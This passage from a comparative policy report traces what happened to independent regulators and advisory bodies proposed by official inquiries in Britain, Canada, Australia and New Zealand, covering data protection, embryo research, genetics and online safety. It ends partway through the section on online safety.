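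The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 ended that arrangement. A Conservative government had included a similar change in a bill that fell at the 2024 election, and Labour revived it. The new Information Commission came into existence in August 2025 with the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, as its first chair, but the old office kept its functions for another year. Edwards resigned in June 2026 after admitting to "inappropriate" humour. He was the first holder of the post to resign (Stan, 2026, *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*).

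The commission took over on 30 September 2026. Its members are collectively responsible for decisions and its powers are unchanged, according to a government news release, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026). The government was still recruiting a chair. In late November the commission had seven non-executive members and an interim chief executive, according to *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (DCMS, 2026). The culture review, which follows Edwards's departure, should report in early 2027.

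Britain thus has an independent, multi-member data protection regulator 48 years after Lindop proposed one. Calling this late adoption of the committee's design would be misleading, because the government's reasons for the board did not depend on Lindop. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026), the minister told the Lords that the model would bring greater clarity and was common among British regulators. Ministers also appoint the non-executive members, so the board does not fully resolve Hattersley's worry about independence from the government.

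Britain has adopted other parts of the design separately. The regulator now supervises the police and intelligence services under their own data protection rules, though with wide exemptions for national security. The 2025 act allows the regulator to compel people to attend interviews, which is similar to the power to call witnesses that Lindop proposed. Since February 2026 the regulator has also been able to make an organisation commission an outside report on its own practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner*.

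Britain still lacks the legally binding codes for each sector on which Lindop's system depended. The regulator must write statutory codes on a few subjects, including data sharing and children's use of online services. Courts must take these codes into account, but breaking one is not in itself unlawful. Ministers can require further codes, but the Data Protection Act 2018, as reproduced by Better Regulation, describes these as "guidance as to good practice". The proposal therefore counts as first created in weaker form. Today the regulator has a board and can impose much larger penalties than the 1984 act allowed, but not the binding codes.

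Critics now complain more about how the regulator uses its powers than about the powers themselves. Open Rights Group's campaign page *Reset the ICO* reports that only one of 25,582 complaints in 2024 led to "regulatory action". That count of one exaggerates the inactivity because it leaves out cases the office settled with advice or informal pressure, but it is still very low for a regulator that can impose such large fines.

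## Embryo research and fertility treatment in Britain and Canada

In July 1984, the month the Data Protection Act became law, another British committee recommended a much stronger regulator than the Registrar: a public body that would license fertility clinics and every experiment on a human embryo. Margaret Thatcher's government had rejected the authority Lindop proposed, but it created this one largely as recommended. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing in August 1991. A Canadian royal commission proposed a similar body in 1993. The resulting agency never licensed a clinic, and the government announced its closure six years after setting it up.

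### The Warnock Committee's proposal

In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth in England to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF also allowed scientists to study living human embryos in the laboratory, and no British law dealt specifically with either the treatment or the research. In July 1982 the government appointed the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of 16 that included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. In the letters the committee received from the public, opponents of IVF, embryo research and surrogacy outnumbered supporters by 50 to one, according to the British Academy's *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years*.

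The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) contains 64 recommendations. The committee called the creation of a statutory licensing authority "by far the most urgent" of these, since the others could have no practical effect without it. The authority would be independent of government, health authorities and research institutions, with a lay chair and many lay members. It would license clinics and approve research projects one by one, and its inspectors would check that licence holders met their conditions. Unlicensed research on an embryo would be a crime.

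The committee asked Parliament, rather than the authority, to set the outer limit of research by making it an offence to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. An American ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*.

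The 14-day limit suited researchers, because in 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive for anything like that long. Scientists came close to the limit only in 2016. Opponents got a fixed boundary that the authority could not relax by itself. Three committee members still opposed all embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for it, but no member dissented from the proposal for a licensing authority.

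### The threat of a ban

Many MPs wanted to ban embryo research altogether. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who by then sat as an Ulster Unionist, introduced a private member's bill, which is sponsored by a backbencher rather than the government. The bill would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient, and would have required a minister to authorise every use of IVF. In February 1985 the Commons backed it at second reading by 238 votes to 66.

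Powell's bill would have outlawed two programmes that the Medical Research Council, the main public funder of medical science, was supporting. The embryologist and doctor Peter Braude worked on one of them. According to Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, which summarises a talk he gave in 2023, the scientists wrote to the council, which let Braude assemble a group to advise MPs. The group's members wrote briefings and sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night while MPs worked on amendments. The bill's opponents then made long speeches at its final stage until it ran out of time.

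Braude's group became a permanent campaign for embryo research, and the trust grew out of that campaign. His account may therefore overstate what the researchers achieved, since parliamentary tactics stopped the bill, but it is good evidence of why they organised. MPs could propose a ban again in any session, and several did in the following years. A licence under an act of Parliament would give researchers legal protection that their own professional bodies could not provide.

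### The voluntary authority

The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had been preparing a scheme of their own. In March 1985 they founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority as an interim measure, according to AIM25's *Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists*. Dame Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London, chaired it. It inspected clinics and issued licences that had no legal force. The scheme cost only £82,000 in total in 1985–86, according to Hansard.

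A voluntary scheme can prepare the way for a statutory body, because clinics get used to inspection and officials can see how licensing works, but it can also become a reason to do nothing. Britain showed signs of both. The government did not consult on legislation until December 1986, and Braude described this period as one of procrastination. About 70% of responses to the consultation supported a statutory authority. The voluntary authority renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority in December 1988, which made it harder for ministers to treat it as the permanent answer.

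Parliament was considering a ban on embryo research, which may have made the professions more eager to replace their own scheme. The voluntary authority could reassure MPs that somebody was checking the clinics, but it could not keep research legal if they banned it.

### The free vote of 1990

Ministers avoided taking sides on embryo research. A white paper in November 1987 proposed a statutory licensing authority but left Parliament to choose between licensed research and, in effect, a ban. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now In Embryo*, written soon afterwards, estimated from earlier votes that four in five MPs thought an embryo should have full human rights. The estimate was poor because only about 300 of the 650 MPs had voted on Powell's bill.

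The government's bill reached the House of Lords in late 1989. According to a commentary in the text archive of IDS Mannheim, a German language institute, the bill contained two versions of the crucial clause, one allowing licensed embryo research and the other prohibiting it. The parties mostly gave their members a free vote. Offering both versions also protected the proposed authority, because fertility clinics would need a regulator whichever one Parliament chose.

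Days before the Commons vote, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced its first successes in testing IVF embryos to help couples avoid passing on inherited disease. The Warnock Committee had thought such testing was unlikely to be practical for a long time. Braude believed the news made it hard to vote against research. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 in favour of licensed research, and the act became law that November.

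The two Commons votes were on different questions, but comparing them is useful. The number of MPs voting against research fell only from 238 to 193, while the number voting for it rose from 66 to 364. Most of the added support must have come from MPs who had not voted in 1985 or had entered Parliament since. The campaign probably did more to get sympathetic MPs to vote than to convert opponents.

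*The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff who test embryos, describes creating the authority as crucial to the act's passage because it made research publicly accountable. This is plausible, but the vote cannot confirm it, since MPs could not vote to allow research without a licensing authority.

The act adopted the committee's main design, including the 14-day limit, a lay chair and criminal penalties for unlicensed work. The body therefore counts as created as proposed, seven years after the committee's report.

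### The attempt to abolish the authority

In July 2010 a new coalition government, which was reducing the number of health bodies, proposed to split up the HFEA's work. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, would regulate clinics, and a new research regulator would license research. An earlier plan to merge the HFEA with the Human Tissue Authority had failed in 2007 after a parliamentary committee opposed it. This time Parliament passed the Public Bodies Act 2011, which allowed ministers to transfer the HFEA's functions by order.

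Ministers consulted in 2012 on transferring the HFEA's work to the Care Quality Commission, found that most respondents opposed the move, and dropped the plan in January 2013. The commission had failed to act on warnings of abuse at Winterbourne View, a private hospital, and in March 2012 the Commons Public Accounts Committee said it should not take on the HFEA's work. The transfer would also have saved taxpayers little, because clinics paid most of the HFEA's costs through fees.

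There was also an argument of principle. Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority Fit for Purpose?* (2010) described the HFEA's main purpose as maintaining respect for the human embryo, with the protection of patients as an addition. A general inspector of hospitals had little experience of such decisions. It is hard to say how much each of these reasons counted. *Time Line in HFEA Developments and Regulatory Challenges* (Agrawal, Burt and Homburg, 2013) still described the HFEA's future as insecure, but the HFEA kept its functions and reached its thirtieth anniversary in 2021. More recent criticism has concentrated on the act. For example, *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* calls for fundamental reform while supporting stronger rules on counselling and on how many families one donor can help.

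### Canada's royal commission

In Canada, the pressure for an inquiry came partly from outside medicine. McTeer's *The Federal Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies* describes a coalition of citizens who lobbied for a royal commission because they were worried about the technologies' effects, especially on women's health. The federal government appointed one in October 1989 under Patricia Baird, a medical geneticist.

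More than 40,000 people took part in the work of Canada's Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies, and over 300 researchers carried out studies for it. Its 1993 report, *Proceed with Care*, recommended criminal bans on some practices, such as selling eggs and paying for surrogacy, and a National Reproductive Technologies Commission to license others. The new body would have 12 members, normally at least half of them women. It would cover IVF, donor insemination and embryo research, as well as prenatal diagnosis and the use of fetal tissue, which were outside the remit of Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Licensed clinics would not be allowed to provide services for profit.

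Canadian professional associations already had guidelines, but the commission found that practice varied widely. Some doctors were using sperm from donors who had not been tested for HIV. No Canadian body, public or private, had overall responsibility for the field, so Canada had nothing like Britain's voluntary authority to build on.

The commission also faced a constitutional problem that Warnock's committee did not, because Canada's provinces are responsible for most health care. The commission argued that the federal Parliament could still act under its power to legislate for "peace, order, and good government", which covers distinct matters of national concern. One province's failure to regulate would affect people elsewhere, for instance because patients could travel to a province with looser rules. The commission also cited the federal power over criminal law, among other powers.

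Three federal bills failed before Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in March 2004, more than ten years after the report. The act banned human cloning and payment for surrogacy, eggs or sperm, and required a licence for most other fertility work. A new federal agency, Assisted Human Reproduction Canada, would issue the licences, but only after the health ministry, Health Canada, had written the regulations.

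### An agency that never licensed a clinic

The agency came into existence in January 2006, and its board first met in March 2007. The philosopher Françoise Baylis, who sat on the board until 2010 and later criticised both the ministry and the agency, wrote in *The Demise of Assisted Human Reproduction Canada* (2012) that the government had appointed only two of the 25 candidates an expert committee had shortlisted. The original board had no patient representative. The agency cost $10.5 million a year. By December 2010 the government had made only one of the about 30 regulations that the act anticipated, and that regulation, on consent, did not allow the agency to license anyone.

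Clinics carried on much as before. A transitional provision in the act let anyone who had carried out an activity in the previous year continue without a licence until a date to be set by regulation. The ministry never set the date. It first attributed the delay to a cabinet directive on how to prepare regulations, and later said it was waiting for the Supreme Court.

According to Snow's *Failure to Reproduce* (2014), Quebec challenged much of the act in court. It accepted some of the criminal bans but argued that the licensing scheme regulated medicine, a provincial matter. The Quebec Court of Appeal agreed in June 2008, and the federal government appealed. The Supreme Court of Canada split when it ruled in December 2010, in *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act*. Four judges would have upheld everything that Quebec had challenged, and four would have struck it all down. The ninth,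 Thomas Cromwell, mostly sided with the second group, so the court struck down the licensing of clinics by five votes to four. It upheld some contested provisions, including the ones on consent and on repaying donors' and surrogates' expenses.

The government had defended the act as criminal law, and the court did not rule on the royal commission's broader argument about national concern. Relying on criminal law was reasonable in 2004. Mitchell's *Not a General Regulatory Power* recounts that the court had already upheld a federal scheme for licensing gun owners under the criminal law power.

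Snow thinks the royal commission unintentionally weakened the federal case by presenting assisted reproduction largely as a useful medical service that needed good national standards, because such services fall to the provinces. The judgment partly supports this argument. The four judges who would have struck down the whole scheme relied on the commission's work to conclude that Parliament wanted to set national standards, not suppress a harm. The other four thought the commission's remarks about benefits did not show Parliament's main purpose. Different wording might have changed one vote, but a report that condemned IVF would have been a poor basis for a law meant to make it safely available.

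### The closure of the agency

Quebec had not challenged the sections that established the agency, so the agency survived the judgment, but without its main function. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the agency could continue everything it was then doing (openparliament.ca). The government announced the agency's closure in the March 2012 federal budget, and Parliament approved it in a very large budget bill. Health Canada took over the remaining work.

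A ministry spokesman blamed the court's ruling for the agency's closure, according to *The agency was largely useless but its shuttering curtails federal oversight* in Maclean's. Downie and Baylis (2019), in *The Tale of Assisted Human Reproduction Canada*, partly agree but also blame a series of missed opportunities to regulate. Legal scholars Lemmens and Martin (2017), in *Introduction to "Regulating Creation"*, suggest that the litigation may have given the federal government an excuse not to use powers it still had. This seems right at least for the period after the ruling, because the court had upheld the federal rules on expenses, yet Health Canada did not bring them into force until June 2020.

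The Canadian body counts as "created in weaker form and later closed". The act passed just after the ten-year limit, did not cover prenatal diagnosis or fetal tissue, and made the agency dependent on a ministry for the rules it needed.

### Which differences mattered

Legislation took just over six years in Britain and more than ten in Canada. But delay alone does not explain the outcomes, and it may have helped the British proposal, because a government bill in 1985 would have faced a House of Commons that had just voted heavily for Powell's bill. The delay after legislation is more revealing. The HFEA was licensing within nine months of its act, while Canada's agency took three years to hold a board meeting. The federal government then had another year before any court ruled against it.

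The professions' incentives also differed. British researchers campaigned for regulation because they faced a ban and wanted a licence as protection, although the evidence cannot separate their influence on MPs from that of the Hammersmith announcement. From August 1991, nobody in Britain could lawfully create an embryo outside the body without a licence. In Canada, the law itself contained the prohibitions that many researchers disliked, and clinics could keep working without a licence. This may explain why the ministry felt little pressure to write the regulations, but that is a guess, and I have found no comparable evidence that Canadian clinics obstructed them.

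The constitutional difference is the clearest cause. After the court ruled, no federal agency could license Canadian clinics under that act. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament for intruding on another government's powers, so the HFEA did not face this risk. But the ruling cannot fully explain why the ministry had not used its power to write regulations before then. The ruling also did not require the government to close the agency.

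Whether each body had used its powers probably affected whether it survived. By 2010 every British IVF clinic held an HFEA licence, and the HFEA kept the national register of treatments and donors, so ministers who wanted to abolish it had to find somebody else to do this work. Closing the Canadian agency disrupted no clinic, because none depended on it for a licence. However, the agency had also just lost its main legal power, and two cases are too few to separate the two effects.

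Canada's proposal did not fail for lack of preparation, since its commission consulted far more people and did much more research than Warnock's committee. Legal status does not explain the difference either, because an act of Parliament had established each country's oversight body. The act gave little protection in Canada, where the government had a majority and could put the body's closure in its budget bill.

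## Genetics bodies in Australia and New Zealand

In both Australia and New Zealand, an official inquiry recommended new genetics institutions and the government agreed to at least one of them. Ministers chose legal forms that they controlled, so they could end the new bodies without going to Parliament, and neither body exists today. Canada's government did have to go to Parliament to close its fertility agency, because an act had created it.

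### The case for a Human Genetics Commission of Australia

In 2001 two Australian ministers asked the Australian Law Reform Commission to work with the Australian Health Ethics Committee on a study of how the law should protect people's genetic information. The ethics committee belongs to the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), the main public funder of medical research in Australia. The ministers were worried about privacy and about insurers or employers treating people unfairly because of genetic test results. The inquiry received over 300 written submissions and published 144 recommendations in May 2003. Its central proposal was an independent Human Genetics Commission of Australia, set up under its own act of Parliament.

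The Australian Government (2005) reprinted the recommendations in its formal reply. The new commission's main tasks would be to:

- Advise federal and state governments on developments in human genetics and on their ethical, legal and social effects.
- Identify genetic tests that were sensitive enough to need special treatment.
- Recommend which tests insurers and employers could suitably use, and how they should interpret the results.
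- Help to write national guidelines and to educate professionals and the public.
- Monitor whether governments carried out the rest of the report.

It would report to Parliament every year, and at other times if it chose. It could not license anyone or impose penalties, so it was mostly advisory, although its duties to vet tests and monitor governments went beyond giving advice on request.

The law reform commission usually preferred to use existing institutions, but it argued for a new body in this case because genetics was moving faster than legislatures could write rules. The inquiry therefore proposed fairly few new prohibitions and relied on good advice and careful handling of genetic information, which would work only if somebody kept giving the advice. Several federal and state committees already handled parts of the subject. Tasmania's health department said that a small state could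 not develop and assess genetic services on its own.

About 40 submissions addressed a draft of the proposal, and almost all supported it. Supporters included the Investment and Financial Services Association, which represented life insurers. The New South Wales police worried that the body would add another layer of bureaucracy to forensic DNA testing, but the inquiry did not intend it to do much in that area.

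The serious disagreement was about the body's legal form. Alan Pettigrew, the NHMRC's chief executive, argued strongly for making it a committee of his own organisation. The Australian Law Reform Commission thought a visibly independent body would be better, partly because the public would have more confidence in it. The Commission also argued that the subject extended well beyond health, to insurance, employment, immigration and parentage, and that a committee would be less likely to get enough money to work full time or to keep experienced staff. These doubts deserve some weight, because the inquiry's other author, the ethics committee, was itself an NHMRC committee.

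The federal health department wanted an independent and well-resourced adviser but thought a statutory body was inappropriate because existing regulators could write and administer any new rules. The law reform commission replied that the department was confusing statutory bodies with regulatory ones. An advisory body can have its own act, as the law reform commission did.

The commission added that if the government rejected a separate body, an NHMRC committee with similar functions would be far better than no expert adviser.

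### A committee inside the research council

The government chose the fallback, a new principal committee of the NHMRC, and promised it A$7.6 million over four years in the May 2005 budget (Beran 2005, *Feds to fund new human genetics advisory committee*). The government formally replied to the inquiry in December, two and a half years after the report.

Ministers described the committee as "an independent expert advisory body" and gave it most of the advisory tasks on the inquiry's list, including national leadership and public engagement. They did not mention vetting tests for insurers and employers, monitoring the government's response to the report, or reporting directly to Parliament. They also did not answer the inquiry's argument about independence, saying only that a body within the NHMRC would be an effective way to advise governments and that the NHMRC's existing committees already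 had an important role.

The Human Genetics Advisory Committee left few public records. It worked on guidance for professionals, including an NHMRC guide to medical genetic testing published in 2010, but there is little sign that it provided the national leadership ministers had promised. The inquiry's proposals for changing the law were more successful. In 2006 Parliament amended the Privacy Act to protect genetic information explicitly, much as the inquiry had recommended.

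The committee seems to have ended by mid-2015. The NHMRC appoints its principal committees for three-year terms, and Lab Online's *2015–18 NHMRC committee members announced* lists five for the term that began that July. Two of the five were entirely new, and none was for genetics. If a minister publicly explained why the committee was no longer needed, the explanation attracted little notice. The proposed body counts as created in weaker form and later closed.

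### Life insurance, 2003 to 2026

The inquiry had accepted that life insurers, which set premiums by assessing each applicant's risk, could use relevant genetic test results. It proposed that the Human Genetics Commission examine individual tests and recommend which were reliable enough for insurers to use, and how they should use them. This would have protected applicants from insurers who misunderstood a result, but applicants could still have paid more because of an accurate one.

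This vetting system never operated. In its 2005 reply the government preferred to deal with any misuse of genetic information under the existing Disability Discrimination Act, which allowed insurers to treat people differently on reasonable actuarial grounds. In 2018 a parliamentary committee called for a ban on insurers' use of predictive results. The industry responded in July 2019 with a moratorium that it wrote and supervised itself. Insurers stopped asking for results on policies up to certain limits, such as A$500,000 of death cover. In September 2024 the government announced that it would legislate.

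Parliament passed the ban on 1 April 2026, and it took effect on 8 October. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), an insurer that asks for or uses protected genetic information in life insurance underwriting commits a strict liability offence, so prosecutors do not have to prove intent. The ban also covers information about whether applicants or their relatives have taken a genetic test or been advised to take one, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026). Insurers can still consider diagnosed conditions, symptoms and family history. Applicants may volunteer a result in writing, and an insurer can use it if doing so does not disadvantage the applicant.

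The act created no new body. Customers can take complaints to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which already handles disputes with insurers, and the government must review the law every five years, according to LSJ's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers* (2026).

The 2003 inquiry proposed supervised use of test results, but 23 years later Parliament has prohibited nearly all adverse use, which does not amount to adopting the proposal. The ban is partly a substitute for the missing commission. Supervised use requires an expert body to keep judging new tests, while a ban applies to every predictive test, good or bad, and takes much less expertise to enforce.

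### Two proposals from New Zealand's royal commission

New Zealand's inquiry began with crops and food. In May 2000 the government appointed a Royal Commission on Genetic Modification under Sir Thomas Eichelbaum, a former chief justice, with a doctor, a scientist and an Anglican bishop as the other members. The commissioners received more than 10,000 written submissions, held 13 weeks of formal hearings, and made 49 recommendations in their July 2001 report.

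New Zealand already had a regulator, the Environmental Risk Management Authority, which decided whether anyone could develop, test, import or release a genetically modified organism. The Royal Commission on Genetic Modification thought that the authority did this conscientiously, but that it could hardly settle broad cultural, ethical and spiritual questions while deciding one application at a time. Many Māori, for instance, objected to moving genes between species regardless of whether a particular field trial was safe. The authority agreed that its governing act did not give it a sufficient framework for such concerns.

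The commissioners proposed a Bioethics Council, or Toi te Taiao, with up to 12 members from different disciplines and effective Māori representation. It would consult the public and write guidelines for the regulator and other agencies, which could refer difficult questions to it. The commissioners found it hard to decide whether the guidelines should be binding. They did not want agencies to be free to ignore the council on major ethical matters, but they thought binding rulings would remove useful discretion and make the council too much like a court. They settled on guidelines without legal force. If the council thought a matter needed a firm rule, it could ask the minister to legislate.

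They also proposed a Parliamentary Commissioner on Biotechnology, who would be independent of ministers and report directly and publicly to Parliament. The commissioner would have investigatory powers, watch for new developments, educate the public, and audit the agencies responsible for biotechnology, including the risk management authority, four ministries and the Bioethics Council. They modelled the office on the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, which Parliament had created in 1986. In this report's terms, the Bioethics Council was an advisory body, and the Parliamentary Commissioner would have been an oversight body.

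Supporters of genetic modification seem to have put up little opposition to either proposal. Scoop's *Royal Commission endorses a science-based future* carried a July 2001 statement in which supporters of gene technology said that both had "considerable merit".

### Why ministers accepted the council and refused the commissioner

The government responded within three months, as it had promised. Its reasoning appears in *Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*, a paper from the Office of the Minister for the Environment that the minister, Marian Hobbs, took to cabinet in October 2001.

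Officials accepted the royal commission's argument that existing regulators and ethics committees could not deal properly with national ethical questions. They recommended a Bioethics Council that would advise, write guidelines and encourage public discussion. The paper stressed that the council would not make binding decisions, and that ministers would refer matters to it "as appropriate". The council would replace an advisory council on biotechnology whose two-year term had run out.

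The Bioethics Council was also useful to ministers because creating it would help to justify ending a ban on applications to release genetically modified organisms. The same paper proposed the ban, which would last two years with exceptions mainly for medicines, and one stated purpose was to allow time to set up the council. When Hobbs named the members in December 2002, she called the council "an essential plank in the regulation of GM" that the government had undertaken to establish before the ban expired, according to the New Zealand Government's *Bioethics Council appointed*.

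Officials advised against the Parliamentary Commissioner because the office did not meet criteria that a parliamentary committee had agreed in 1989:

- Parliament should create such an office only to check the arbitrary use of power by the executive.
- The office should perform only functions that the House of Representatives could carry out itself.
- Parliament should create such offices rarely.

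Officials did not say in the paper which criterion the proposal failed. Public education is hard to describe as a check on arbitrary power, but an audit of ministries and regulators fits that description much better, and the government could have accepted an office that only did audits. The royal commission had made its critics' task easier, because its chapter on the proposal relied on the environment commissioner as a precedent and did not discuss the criteria, which were adopted after Parliament created that office.

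Practical objections may have mattered as much. Officials thought existing bodies could do the work and that another oversight body would increase compliance and administration costs. They estimated the office would cost about NZ$2 million a year.

Cabinet agreed that the commissioner's functions were important and asked the Ministry of Research, Science and Technology to arrange for them to be carried out. The royal commission had listed that ministry first among the agencies the commissioner would audit. The ministry later commissioned studies of biotechnology trends and the regulatory system, and published a guide to the rules. In *Review of the Forty-Nine Recommendations of the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*, McGuinness, Versteeg and White (2008) credited the ministry with this work but could not establish that anybody had taken on the independent audit. They complained that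 people with concerns about the technology had nowhere independent to go except the courts. They were not neutral, since they wanted the office to exist, but the gap they describe follows directly from giving an auditor's work to one of the agencies the auditor was meant to audit.

The campaigner Jon Carapiet accused ministers of cherry-picking the royal commission's report, according to Scoop's *Government "cherry picking" of Royal Commission*. The charge is partly fair, because the government accepted the body that could only advise it and refused the one that could investigate it and report in public. But ministers also banned releases, which the royal commission had not asked them to do, so they were not simply choosing the least demanding options.

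### The Bioethics Council, 2002 to 2009

The Bioethics Council's only formal basis was a cabinet minute. The royal commission had named the sections of an existing act that Parliament should copy to create the Parliamentary Commissioner, but it recommended the council without specifying a legal basis.

The government also narrowed the council's role. The royal commission had wanted the council mainly to guide regulators such as the risk management authority. McGuinness and colleagues found that the council advised only ministers and had no formal relationship with the authority, which set up its own ethics panel. The council therefore counts as created in weaker form, even though the government listed the proposal as accepted.

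The council published reports on animal-to-human transplants, on the use of human genes in other organisms and on testing before birth. It brought members of the public together to work through a question, often over several meetings. The State Services Commission, which oversees the public service, reviewed the council in 2005, found its purpose valid and suggested better links with ministers. A group of ministers was set up in November 2006 to coordinate responses to the council's work. By April 2008 the government had still not responded to any of the council's reports, according to McGuinness and colleagues. The council later said that ministers and officials had followed much of its advice. Both statements could be true, because a ministry can use advice without formally replying to it, but this makes it hard for an adviser to prove its worth.

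In November 2008 a National government replaced the Labour one that had set up the council. RNZ's *Bioethics Council to be disbanded* (2009) reported on 8 March 2009 that cabinet would agree to close the council the next day. It then had nine members, four staff and a budget of about NZ$1.3 million a year. The environment minister, Nick Smith, announced the decision on 11 March.

Smith gave two reasons in a statement that Pick-upau (2009), a Brazilian environmental group, reposted. He said that Labour had left a NZ$26 million hole in the Ministry for the Environment's budget, and that the council's work "was somewhat duplicated" by other committees, citing a health ministry committee on assisted reproduction, and the risk management authority and its Māori advisory committee. The council was one of five programmes that he ended or cut back, along with schemes for recycling and for reducing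 the public service's carbon emissions.

The saving was small, at about 5% of the gap that Smith described. The argument about duplication was weaker. The council's substantial work on reproduction did overlap with that of the health ministry's committee, as the Interchurch Bioethics Council's *John Key called on to retain Bioethics Council* partly conceded. But the churches' group pointed out that animal-to-human transplants and several other subjects would be left without a responsible body. The Bioethics Council (2009) replied that an independent review had found no other government body with the same range and focus on public deliberation. The royal commission had already considered the risk management authority and its Māori committee in 2001. It had concluded that they would still be needed for individual applications, and that New Zealand also needed the council for questions of principle.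 Cabinet had agreed, and Smith offered no evidence that this need had changed.

The council's position inside one ministry probably made it more vulnerable. The Ministry for the Environment paid for it, but much of its work concerned medicine. An environment minister choosing between the council and work on fresh water or climate change had little reason to protect it, and the health minister would not gain its funding by defending it. The Interchurch Bioethics Council suggested moving the council to the prime minister's department, where every ministry would have access to its work.

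Britain's Human Genetics Commission, which many submissions to the Australian inquiry had recommended as a model, ended in a similar way. The government set it up in 1999, also without an act of Parliament, to advise on the social and ethical effects of genetics. The coalition that came to power in 2010 closed it in 2012, after a review meant to reduce the number of public bodies. In the commission's final report, its chair, Jonathan Montgomery, credited it with changes to policy and legislation, according to Powerbase's *Human Genetics Commission*. Ministers replaced the commission with a committee of experts to advise the health department on emerging science and bioethics. The new committee covered more subjects, but in Genetic Literacy Project's *Government needs proper advisory committee to make ethical decisions in genetics policy* (2015), a former lay member of the commission complained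 that it lacked the open debate with people affected by genetics. The same coalition failed to break up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which was established by an act of Parliament and licensed clinics.

### What acceptance left out

In both Australia and New Zealand, ministers agreed that the work mattered but changed who controlled it. Australia's government accepted a genetics adviser but put it inside the organisation that the inquiry had wanted it to be separate from. New Zealand's cabinet endorsed the functions of a Parliamentary Commissioner but gave them to a ministry. An official list of accepted recommendations can be accurate about the functions and still omit the change that mattered most to the people who proposed the body. Asking who sets the budget and who can close the body without asking anyone else is more informative.

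The inquiries made some of these changes easier. The Australian inquiry's fallback option let ministers reject a separate body and still claim to be following the report's advice. Leaving it out would have been risky, since the inquiry thought that having no adviser would be the worst result, and the government took two years to offer even a committee. New Zealand's royal commission lost less by saying nothing about the council's legal basis, because ministers might well have refused legislation anyway. But recommending legislation could have made them refuse it openly.

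The NHMRC's committees provide some evidence on whether a statutory footing helps an advisory body survive, because they share a parent organisation and a budget. The NHMRC's act sets out the functions of its ethics and research committees (NHMRC 2024), and both still exist. A separate act of 2002 provides for the committee that licenses embryo research, which also still exists. The genetics committee had no such provision and lasted about nine years. The two committees created in 2015, for health innovation and for translating research into practice, were not among the principal committees that the minister appointed for 2024–27. This is a small sample, and Parliament may have written into law only the committees that any government would have kept. Still, a minister would need Parliament to amend the act before dropping the ethics committee, which wasn't necessary for the genetics committee.

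An act is not enough by itself, as Canada's agency showed. It also matters whether anyone outside government needs the body. No company or clinic had to wait for the Bioethics Council or the Human Genetics Advisory Committee, so none had a commercial reason to object when they closed. The Human Genetics Commission of Australia might have been different. If insurers had depended on its opinion of a test, they would have had a reason to want it adequately staffed, and patients' groups would have had a reason to defend it. The government left out that function in 2005, along with the separate legal status.

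It is harder to say whether the closures did much harm. Genetic testing became an ordinary part of medicine, and it may be reasonable to close a specialist committee when general ones can do its job. The inquiry itself had wanted an independent review of the Australian body after five years. But the question of insurance was still open when Australia's committee closed, and Parliament took another 11 years to settle it. In New Zealand, the royal commission had asked the Bioethics Council to work on genetic discrimination with the Human Rights Commission, but in 2001 the government referred the subject to the Human Rights Commission alone, according to the New Zealand Government's *Summary Of Government's RCGM Decisions*. When Australia passed its ban in 2026, insurers' use of genetic results was still an issue in New Zealand, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's genetic testing bill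 clears Senate, puts New Zealand on notice*.

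## Online safety bodies in Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and Australia

The genetics bodies in Australia and New Zealand had few outside users to defend them, but online abuse produces a steady flow of complaints from victims and parents, and ministers like to have somewhere to send them. Between 2012 and 2019, inquiries in New Zealand, Ireland and Britain each proposed a new public body for part of the problem. New Zealand gave the work to its courts and a non-profit group. Ireland created a commissioner six and a half years after the proposal. Britain chose Ofcom, its existing broadcasting and telecoms regulator, and left the coordination of regulators to a voluntary forum. In Australia, the government set up a small children's office in 2015 to keep an election promise, and later governments kept adding to its powers.

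### New Zealand's tribunal

According to Inforrm's *New Zealand Law Commission briefing on harmful digital communications* (2012), the responsible minister asked the New Zealand Law Commission in May 2012 to deliver one part of its news media review early because of rising concern about cyberbullying of young people. The commission delivered its recommendations and a draft bill on 15 August.

The New Zealand Law Commission's *Harmful Digital Communications* (2012) proposed a new criminal offence for the worst online abuse and a Communications Tribunal for cases where the victim mainly wanted the material removed. According to Scoop's *Law Must Adapt to Combat Harmful Digital Communication*, the tribunal would be a District Court judge with a technical adviser, and could quickly and cheaply order people to take material down or stop harassing someone. An agency would first sort the complaints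 and settle as many as it could. The commission suggested NetSafe, a non-profit online safety group, for this role.

The tribunal would have acted only on complaints, with no power to inspect companies or write rules for them. Price (2012) defended the plan in *Critiquing the Law Commission* but expected most online quarrels to fall below the threshold for harm. He also thought the tribunal might be unable to do much about material from overseas.

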